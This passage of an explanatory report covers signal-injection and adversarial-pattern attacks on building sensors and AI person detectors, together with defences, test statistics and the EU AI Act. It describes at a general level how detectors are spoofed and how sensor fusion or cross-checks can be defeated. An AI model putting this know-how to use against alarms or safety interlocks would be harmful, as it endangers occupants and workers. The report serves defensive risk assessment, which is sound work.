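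The correction was incomplete because the team had assembled the two circuits by hand and they did not match exactly. A manufacturer could match them better by building both into one package. Very strong interference can also push the dummy to the limit of its range, where subtraction no longer works and the system should report a fault. In the pressure test, the alarm threshold was 0.25 volts, about eight times the circuit's normal noise, so the system did not report weaker interference. Tu and colleagues did not test sound or laser attacks. A dummy circuit also offers no protection against a recorded voice or a warm object beside a thermometer.

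A full dummy sensor is impractical for a camera. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) estimates that adding one would almost certainly double both size and price, and that its response might still not match. But many image sensors already have a small equivalent in the permanently covered pixels along the edge of the chip, which the camera uses to establish what black looks like. These pixels share the ordinary pixels' electronics but receive no light from the room.

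Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used such dark pixels to detect radio interference. The standard deviation of the pixels' values averaged 1.5 units in normal operation and 40.4 under attack. The team set a threshold on this spread for each of four sensors, at the point where the system missed attacks as often as it raised false alarms. The resulting error rates ranged from 0.9 to 4.2 percent of frames. The calculation took about a seventh of a millisecond per frame on a small, cheap computer, while a neural network took at least 700 times as long.

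Most cameras don't give customers access to the dark pixels, so the team imitated them by covering ordinary ones. The results are good evidence for the physical principle, but a manufacturer still has to build the check into a product. The team varied the attack's strength, duration, distance and angle, but didn't search for a signal designed to evade the detector. At 20 centimetres, their equipment no longer affected the picture or the dark pixels, though a stronger transmitter could reach farther.

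Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack has almost no chance of evading detection for 30 consecutive frames. They raise one sensor's 2.7 percent error rate to the 30th power, which is valid only if errors in successive frames are independent. An interfering signal that evades the detector in one frame may well evade it in the next, for the same reason that a patterned shirt causes long runs of missed detections. At 30 frames per second, a 2.7 percent error rate would also produce about 49 false alarms a minute if every flagged frame raised an alarm. The team suggests requiring several frames to agree, which a building would certainly need.

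### Random silence and random sampling

An active sensor can test the signals it receives by briefly stopping its own transmission. If an ultrasonic distance sensor is silent but still receives a strong echo, the echo must come from something else. Shin and colleagues used the same principle when their smoke detector checked for bright light while its own beam was off. If the pauses follow a secret random pattern, an attacker has to guess when to stop transmitting. With n independent on-or-off choices, the chance of guessing them all is

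P = (1/2)ⁿ

An attacker who guesses has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten choices right, and about a one in a million chance of getting 20 right. An attacker who listens for each pause can do better by stopping quickly, so the sensor has to sample fast enough to detect the delay before the attacker stops.

Some passive sensors, which do not transmit, can briefly switch off their sensing element. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* explains that if the circuit still registers a signal during the pause, interference has very probably entered the wiring. The sensor measures nothing during the pause, which matters little for a room thermometer but more for a camera watching a door.

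Random sampling instead varies the rate at which the converter takes measurements. The 49 kHz signal described earlier looks like a steady 1 kHz tone only while the converter takes exactly 48,000 measurements a second. If the rate varies between 47,000 and 48,500, the false tone moves between 2 and 0.5 kHz, and the attacker can't hold it at a chosen pitch. This disrupts a precise false signal but doesn't remove the interference.

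Xiao and colleagues rate randomisation as cheap and easy to maintain, and extra sensors as expensive, disruptive and demanding to maintain. But randomisation can't detect an attack that only reflects the sensor's own signal. The reflectors that hid an intruder from a radar in the mmVeil experiment return no signal when the radar stops transmitting. The panel that imitated human movement to a Wi-Fi receiver also returns nothing when the Wi-Fi transmitter stops, unless it has another transmission to reflect. Randomisation also misses printed patterns, because they reflect the room's light as an ordinary surface would.

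### Asking a person

A guard who checks an alert can recognise a coat stand or a clarinet. Human confirmation is especially useful against adversarial patterns that create false detections, because people and models usually make different mistakes. It helps much less when events are hidden from the model, because a guard who reviews only alerts won't see an intruder the model missed unless another sensor prompts a check of the video.

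The guard also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the camera's data link, such as a phone call to someone nearby or a walk along the corridor. If an attacker has replaced the live picture with last night's footage, the model will report that the office is empty, and a guard looking at the same footage will agree.

In the Kenwood case, the school district's safety department had cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and acted on the alert. A cancellation should therefore replace the alert on every screen where it appeared, including an enlarged image on a phone.

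### One sensor or both

Adding a sensor can make a building more secure or less secure, depending on the rule that combines the results. Suppose that an intruder in a patterned shirt enters the office. The camera's model misses 90 percent of such entries, an independent radar misses 5 percent, and the errors are unrelated. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the system misses an entry only when both do:

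0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

If both have to detect him, the alarm works only when neither sensor misses him:

1 − (0.10 × 0.95) = 90.5%

With the second rule, the building has paid for a radar and become slightly easier to enter than with the camera alone.

The first rule produces more false alarms. Suppose the camera raises a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet nights and the radar on 2 percent. At least one of them will do so on about 3 percent of nights, or 11 times a year. Under the guidance described earlier, police stop responding after three false calls within twelve months, and this system would make three in a little over three months. If both sensors must agree, a false alarm occurs about once in 14 years.

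Without an attack, the camera misses 5 percent of entries. The table adds two compromises. The first uses a door contact, a switch that detects the door opening, which also misses 5 percent of entries and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of nights. In the second, a reviewer dismisses 5 percent of real alerts and 95 percent of false ones.

| Rule | Missed without an attack | Missed under attack | False alarms per year |
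|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 90% | 3.7 |
| Radar alone | 5% | 5% | 7.3 |
| Either camera or radar | 0.25% | 4.5% | 10.9 |
| Both camera and radar | 9.75% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Any two of camera, radar and door contact | 0.7% | 8.8% | 0.2 |
| Either camera or radar, then a reviewer | 5.2% | 9.3% | 0.5 |

In an installer's tests with ordinary visitors, the fourth rule would miss fewer than one entry in ten and produce almost no false alarms. It fails only when someone attacks the camera. Under this attack, the third rule seems hardly better than the radar alone, but the camera would provide the protection if the next intruder carried reflectors instead of wearing a pattern.

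The response can also depend on the strength of the evidence. One detection could make the system save the video and alert a guard, while a second detection or the guard's confirmation could make it call the police. An intruder who hides from the camera would then delay the police call, but the building would still respond.

### When combined sensors fail together

Some systems merge readings into one estimate instead of letting each sensor vote. A common method gives more weight to sensors that it considers more precise:

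wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²)

where σᵢ is the expected error of sensor i. In the meeting room, suppose the software assumes an error of one person for the camera and four for the carbon dioxide estimate. The camera then gets 94 percent of the weight. If it reports two people and the carbon dioxide implies 12, the combined estimate is 2.6. The second sensor is present, but it has almost no influence on the fan.

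Xiao and colleagues describe two attacks on systems that combine several sensors. In the first, Nashimoto and colleagues found that falsifying the dominant sensor could change a tilt estimate based on a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. Shen and colleagues found a similar weakness in software that locates a self-driving car from satellite navigation, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. When the motion sensors and lidar were both uncertain, the satellite signal dominated, and a false one could control the estimated position. An attacker may therefore need to falsify only one sensor, after waiting for the measurements from the others to become uncertain.

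The software can avoid this failure by comparing the readings before averaging them. In the meeting room, the gap of ten people is more than twice what the assumed errors would normally explain, so the controller should report a disagreement instead of averaging the readings. Designers can also cap the weight of any one sensor, though this makes the estimate less accurate when all the sensors are working.

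A shared power line or network can make the calculation for independent sensors far too optimistic. If c is the probability that one cause disables both, and p₁ and p₂ are their separate miss rates, the probability that both miss an event is

P = c + (1 − c)p₁p₂

In the office, a 10 percent chance that an intruder has disabled the network connecting both the camera and the radar raises the miss rate for the either-sensor rule from 4.5 to 14 percent. Extra sensors on that network would hardly lower the rate, and they would not help against interference that travels through shared wiring. Xiao and colleagues suggest a cheaper form of redundancy, which is to put several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies inside one accelerometer. This could help against sound, but the elements would still share a power supply.

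Two sensors can also fail together if they share software. Two cameras that run the same person detector may both miss someone wearing a shirt with a pattern that fools it. A camera and a radar may use different physical principles but send their results through one controller, where an attacker can change both. A buyer should trace each measurement from the room to the alarm and look for any component that both paths use.

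The most direct attack on cross-checking makes both sensors report the same false thing. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) studies this for vehicles that combine cameras with lidar. Fusion software normally rejects an object that only the lidar detects, so the attack also gives the camera matching false evidence. The researchers inserted the expected camera boxes and lidar points into the software without producing them physically, so they tested how the software responds when the sensors agree, but not how easily someone could create both signals at the right place and time. The heated T-shirt that hid its wearer from visible and thermal cameras is stronger evidence that a coordinated attack can work in a real room.

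### Different defaults for doors, fire and ventilation

After detecting a disagreement, the system needs a default action until people find out which reading is wrong, and the right default depends on which mistake does more harm. He and colleagues report that people prefer a home lock to refuse anyone it doesn't recognise, but would rather let an unauthorised person control the lights than leave residents in the dark.

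| System | Response to disagreement | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside door | Stay locked from outside, open freely from inside | An employee has to wait for a guard |
| Fire alarm | Treat the report as a possible fire | Unnecessary evacuations |
| Room ventilation | Supply air for the higher occupancy estimate | Wasted energy |
| Machine | Go to a tested safe state, usually a stop | Lost production |

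A rule that grants access when a sensor detects nothing is particularly weak. He et al. point out that attackers can easily block many sensors, and a blocked sensor may give the same reading as one in an empty room. A door should open only when the system has positive evidence of an authorised person, and missing data should count as a fault.

Fire safety and door security can conflict. Ozmen and colleagues give the example of a home that unlocks its door when it receives a fire alarm. An attacker can keep the door locked during a fire by suppressing the alarm, or unlock it by faking one. A mechanical handle on the inside removes much of this conflict, because people can leave without waiting for the alarm signal and the door can stay locked from outside. Firefighters then need their own way in.

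As with intruder detection, requiring two fire detectors to agree reduces false evacuations but increases the chance of missing a real fire. A system could instead warn staff after one detector responds and signal an evacuation if a second responds, someone confirms smoke, or a short time limit expires. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on the building and its occupants. A camera image without flames should not cancel a smoke detector's alarm, because smoke often spreads before flames are visible and the fire may be out of view.

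Even stopping equipment can be unsafe if each part stops separately, as happened in the laboratory when the exhaust fans kept running without the supply fans. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state for the whole system. If a ventilation system's outdoor sensor is suspect, this might mean running the heating coil's pumps and keeping supply and exhaust in balance.

An attacker may also deliberately cause measurements to disagree in order to lock people out or stop work. The building needs a manual way to keep operating, such as entering a trusted temperature by hand, as the engineer did. That override should require authorisation and appear on the operator's screen. It should also expire after a set time, because a temporary value may otherwise remain in use after the season changes.

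### Interlocks that do not recognise people

An interlock prevents a machine from moving when it is unsafe, for example by cutting power to a robot arm when someone opens its gate. A safety-rated interlock must also detect many of its own faults and stop the machine when they occur. Designers commonly use two separate channels, which must agree that movement is safe. Requiring agreement protects people because either channel alone can stop the arm.

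Some interlocks use a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening. Anything that breaks a beam stops the machine, whether a hand, a box or a patterned sweatshirt, and so does a failed lamp. Unlike the curtain, an AI camera has to identify the object, and its failures depend on clothing, posture, light and training data, which makes them hard to predict from tests of its components.

A camera that detects 99 percent of approaches to a robot will miss someone about once every five shifts if a worker approaches 20 times per shift, even though that detection rate would be impressive in many published tests. Machine-safety engineers often need dangerous failures to occur less than once in a million hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for one installation. For simpler equipment,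 engineers can support the claim with known component failure rates, duplicate channels and automatic self-tests. They have no comparable way to calculate how often a camera will fail when someone wears a new pattern.

The camera can still make the workplace safer if its output can only slow the robot or request a stop. It might slow the robot when a person is several metres away, but it should not be able to cancel a stop or restart the arm. If the camera fails to detect a worker in a patterned sweatshirt, the robot does not slow down early, but the light curtain still stops it before the worker can reach the arm.

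## Testing installed systems and the evidence from outside the laboratory

Accuracy tests use the temperatures, sounds or light that a sensor is meant to measure, not the signals an attacker would choose. A supplier can therefore truthfully describe a thermometer as accurate to half a degree even if a radio transmitter can shift its reading by ten degrees.

Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) tests come closer, because they expose equipment to radio interference. But they cover only certain frequency ranges, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and the test signals are limited in strength and variety. A device can therefore pass and still respond to a signal the test left out. EMC tests also don't cover sound or laser light.

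Assembly can introduce further faults that a test of the bare sensor would not reveal. Xiao and colleagues learned from system developers that some vibration sensors give inaccurate readings when mounted at certain points on a circuit board, because the assembled board has its own resonances.

### How PhyFuzz searches for faults

Researchers have mostly looked for such faults by hand, often with a sweep, which steps through the frequencies one by one. Sweeps are slow, and researchers must decide beforehand which other properties of the signal to vary. *PhyFuzz*, presented by Zheng, Wu and colleagues at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, automates the search by adapting fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of unexpected inputs.

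The program describes each test signal by its strength, frequency, phase (its starting point in the wave) and modulation (how it varies over time). It starts with a random combination of these values and sends the resulting signal to the sensor as sound, laser light or radio waves.

The program then has to judge the response without seeing inside the sensor. Beforehand, it records the undisturbed sensor for a long period and calculates features of the output, such as its average and its spread. For each feature it stores the normal minimum and maximum. If a test pushes a feature f above its normal range, the program calculates

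v = ⌊(f − f_max) / (f_max − f_min)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a light sensor's average normally lies between 10 and 14, and a test raises it to 23. The excess is 9 and the normal range is 4 wide, so v = 2. Values below the range get negative numbers, and normal values get zero. The list of these whole numbers summarises the response in the same form for a microphone as for a camera.

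Next, the program scores the signal:

score = 0.2 × size of the response + 0.8 × distance from the most similar earlier response

If the program has already recorded the responses (0, 0) and (6, 0), another signal that produces (6, 0) scores only 1.2, because the response is large but not new. A signal that produces (0, 2) scores 2.0, with 0.4 for size and 1.6 for novelty. The program keeps signals that cause new responses, picks the one with the highest score and alters it to make the next batch. A sweep, by contrast, can record the same fault at neighbouring frequencies for hours.

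Finally, the program repeats the tests that caused large deviations and compares the confirmed deviations with templates of known faults. A specialist can then focus on those that match no template.

### What the 46 vulnerabilities mean

PhyFuzz found 46 vulnerabilities on 13 sensors of nine types, including microphones, cameras, and pressure, light and humidity sensors. Six had not been disclosed before, including a camera vulnerability whose cause the team could not establish. The team counted how a signal enters a sensor separately from what the circuit then does with it, so a single attack can account for two of the 46.

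Ultrasound shifted one microphone's output by up to 47 percent of its range, but radio waves shifted the readings of the colour, light, pressure and humidity sensors by only 0.4 to 1.3 percent. The humidity shift was about one percentage point, which would hardly matter in an office. For one of the pressure sensors, 0.4 percent of the range is about 320 pascals, far more than the differences of a few pascals that hospital isolation rooms depend on, although those rooms use a different kind of sensor.

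Zheng and colleagues compared PhyFuzz with sweeps of similar length on four sensors. They report that PhyFuzz found the greatest variety of faults 27 times as fast on average. The figures for the four sensors range from under 3 to about 76, so the average is a poor predictor of the result on another sensor. On one accelerometer, PhyFuzz recorded only 9 percent more faulty responses per test than the sweep.

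Zheng and colleagues tested bare sensors from 10 centimetres away, without the casing a finished product would have. The prototype doesn't cover active sensors such as radar, large integrated systems, or interference through power cables. One camera showed no significant response, but the transmitter was weak, so this is poor evidence that the camera is immune. Two well-studied sensors responded at somewhat different frequencies from those in earlier research, which the team attributes to differences in manufacturing. A replacement part may therefore behave differently from the one that passed the test.

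PhyFuzz is most useful to manufacturers and to large buyers who can test a sensor before ordering hundreds, but its results don't show whether a burglar alarm will go off.

### Testing the whole installation

Testing an installed system requires the owner's written permission. The monitoring centre must know when the test will take place, and someone must provide other protection while a fire detector or a machine's safety stop is out of service.

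Testers should decide beforehand what counts as success. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) distinguishes levels of security by the attacker's goal, from disrupting a reading to producing a precise false signal. A thermometer that jumps about under interference has failed less seriously than one that steadily shows a temperature the attacker chose, because software can recognise the erratic readings as a fault.

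| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Sensor model, firmware and detector version | An update can improve or worsen the result |
| Distance, angle and lighting | A pattern that works at four metres may fail at eight |
| Every trial, including failures | A few chosen clips can make a weak attack look reliable |
| Results without the attack | The camera may miss some people anyway |
| What the whole system did | An alarm may sound despite missed frames, or sound and bring nobody |
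| False alarms over several weeks | Staff may switch off an oversensitive system |

A trial should normally be a complete visit, such as one walk from the door to the desk, rather than a single video frame. Testers should alternate walks in the patterned shirt with walks in a plain one, so that changes in daylight affect both equally. They should keep recording until somebody responds or it is clear that nobody will. At Kenwood High School, a test that ended when the reviewers cancelled the alert would have counted it as harmless.

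### Ten successes out of ten

Suppose a tester walks past an office camera ten times in a patterned shirt, and the alarm fails every time. The observed success rate is 100 percent, but an attack that usually works can also produce a perfect run of ten. If p is the true success rate, the chance of such a run is p¹⁰. Setting this to 2.5 percent gives the lower end of the usual 95 percent interval:

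p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 69 to 100 percent. Likewise, if a new detector catches the tester ten times out of ten, the attack may still succeed up to 31 percent of the time.

| Successful attacks | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| 30 of 30 | 88–100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 0 of 100 | 0–4% |

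Showing by this method that an attack succeeds less than 1 percent of the time would take 368 trials without a success.

Comparisons need more trials than people expect. If the camera misses 2 of 20 walks in a plain shirt and 6 of 20 in a patterned one, that is only weak evidence that the pattern raises the miss rate, even though the rate tripled in the test. If the shirt made no difference, chance would still divide eight misses at least this unevenly about 24 percent of the time. With 10 and 30 misses in 100 walks each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

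Measuring how often a system raises false alarms requires observing it over time as well as running trials. A system that raises none in thirty nights could still raise them on 12 percent of nights, or more than 40 nights a year.

These intervals cover only chance variation between repeated trials under the same conditions. Ten walks by one person on one evening provide no information about taller people, winter light or the next firmware version. Spreading the same number of walks over several people and days gives less tidy but more useful results.

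### Accidents, hacking and deception

Some events that look like attacks on sensors are accidents. Nobody was trying to deceive the laboratory's heating program, or the software that mistook a bag of Doritos or a clarinet for a gun. These cases show how a false reading can spread through a building, but not that criminals cause such readings on purpose.

Ordinary hacking of cameras is well documented. SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* reports that an attacker took control of more than 14,530 Dahua devices between 17 June and 22 July 2026 by guessing passwords and using known flaws in the login software. On 1,923 cameras, the attacker left a hidden account that survives a password change and, on most firmware versions, a factory reset. Someone who controls a camera could replace its video, but this attacker's purpose is unknown. A better person detector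 would not have helped, because the attacker did not need to put anything in front of a lens. Operators can reduce the risk by updating firmware, keeping cameras off the open internet and checking which accounts exist on each device.

Most recorded cases of physical deception are experiments or demonstrations. The laser aimed from a bell tower, the reflectors that hid a robot from radar and noRecognition's wrapped car show what a prepared team can do, but they don't show how often criminals try such attacks.

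There are two plausible reasons why so few attacks are on record. Burglars may rarely use computed patterns because it is easier to follow an employee through an open door. Successful deception is also hard to notice. The security firm Hunt.io discovered the Dahua campaign because the attacker had left 2,616 files on an open server, but an intruder wearing a patterned shirt would leave no such files. A technician who finds a strange temperature reading will probably replace the sensor without investigating further, and a company that does recognise an attack may prefer not to publicise it.

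The lack of known cases is weak evidence that buildings are safe, and laboratory success rates don't measure how common attacks are. Operators could improve the evidence by keeping the original sensor readings after an unexplained failure and noting whether anyone checked for tampering.

### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires measures for high-risk AI systems to address, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act calls these adversarial examples, and a shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector fits the description. The same paragraph of the Act requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its output, which seems broad enough to cover ultrasound aimed at a microphone.

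*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates this adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which concerns unintended changes, such as conditions that differ from the training data. Article 15 addresses both. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup systems as one way to do this. Suppliers must also state accuracy figures in the instructions. But the article sets no maximum attack success rate, and the required level of robustness depends on the circumstances.

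None of this applies to high-risk systems as of December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system that a private office installs in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply with Article 15.

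Technical standards are late too. A supplier that follows an officially published harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for AI had appeared, on quality management, and that the others were still in development.

The Act also leaves out many systems in buildings:

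| System | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Lobby camera that searches for faces on a watch list | High-risk, as remote biometric identification |
| Face reader that checks a badge holder's identity | Outside the high-risk biometric category |
| Camera that evaluates employees' performance | High-risk, as an employment use |
| Occupancy model that only saves energy | Generally not high-risk |
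| Person detector that protects workers from a machine | Separate rules due by 2 August 2028 |

The exclusion for face readers is surprising because their whole purpose is security. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* reproduces the wording, which exempts systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. An explanatory passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions access to premises. A face reader that picks an employee out of the whole workforce by face alone fits the exemption less clearly, so a buyer should ask how the supplier classifies it. For either type, the buyer can write the existing test standards for liveness and injection into the contract.

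The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system now has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience, efficiency or automation don't qualify. An operator who uses a people counter to decide when a robot may move could therefore be relying on a product that its supplier never designed or tested for safety.

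For machinery, the Commission must write the AI requirements into separate legislation. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, notes that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the new legislation contains. Until then, a buyer who wants evidence of resistance to attack has to ask for it in the contract.

### Ranking the defences

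Without reliable figures on how often attacks occur, an operator can't calculate the risk precisely, but can still make a rough ranking based on consequence, exposure and cost. Consequence comes first, and means the worst that could happen if the reading were false and nobody noticed. Exposure covers who can reach the sensor, what they would need to know, and how often conditions allow an attack. Cost includes maintenance and responding to false alarms as well as the purchase price.

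| Decision that depends on AI | Consequence | Exposure | First defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a robot near a worker | Injury or death | Every shift | Interlock that doesn't need to recognise people | High, but necessary |
| Unlocking an outside door by voice | Intruder gets in | Anyone within range | Disconnect the lock from the assistant | Almost none |
| Detecting intruders at night | Missed burglary | Anyone who can enter | Let a door contact or radar also raise the alarm | Moderate, with more false alarms |
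| Setting ventilation by camera | Stale air | Few deliberate attackers, but frequent errors | Carbon dioxide sensor | Low |
| Switching on corridor lights | Brief inconvenience | Anyone | Wall switch | Almost none |

The robot ranks first because a person could die, but the operator can disconnect the door lock the same afternoon. Cheap changes that remove a risk entirely don't have to wait for an expensive project higher on the list.

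For property, a break-even calculation helps. If a defence costs K a year and prevents a share r of successful burglaries, each of which would cost L, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a successful burglary without it exceeds

p = K / (rL)

Suppose a burglary would cost 40,000 dollars and a second camera would prevent half of all burglaries for 1,000 dollars a year. The camera is worth buying if the chance of a burglary exceeds 5 percent a year. A door contact that prevents the same share for 100 dollars a year is worth buying if the chance exceeds 0.5 percent. The operator can therefore choose to buy the door contact first without knowing the true chance. This calculation doesn't suit the robot, because the operator has to meet safety requirements whatever the estimated chance of an attack.

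Xiao and colleagues also rate how much expertise each defence requires. They rate anomaly detection as highly demanding and access controls as manageable with little technical background. A small office may therefore gain more from checking who can change its sensor readings than from an anomaly detector that nobody on site can adjust.

Where two defences cost about the same, the one that also catches ordinary faults should come first. A second outdoor thermometer can expose a broken sensor as well as a spoofed one, while an ultrasound filter helps only if someone sends an inaudible command.
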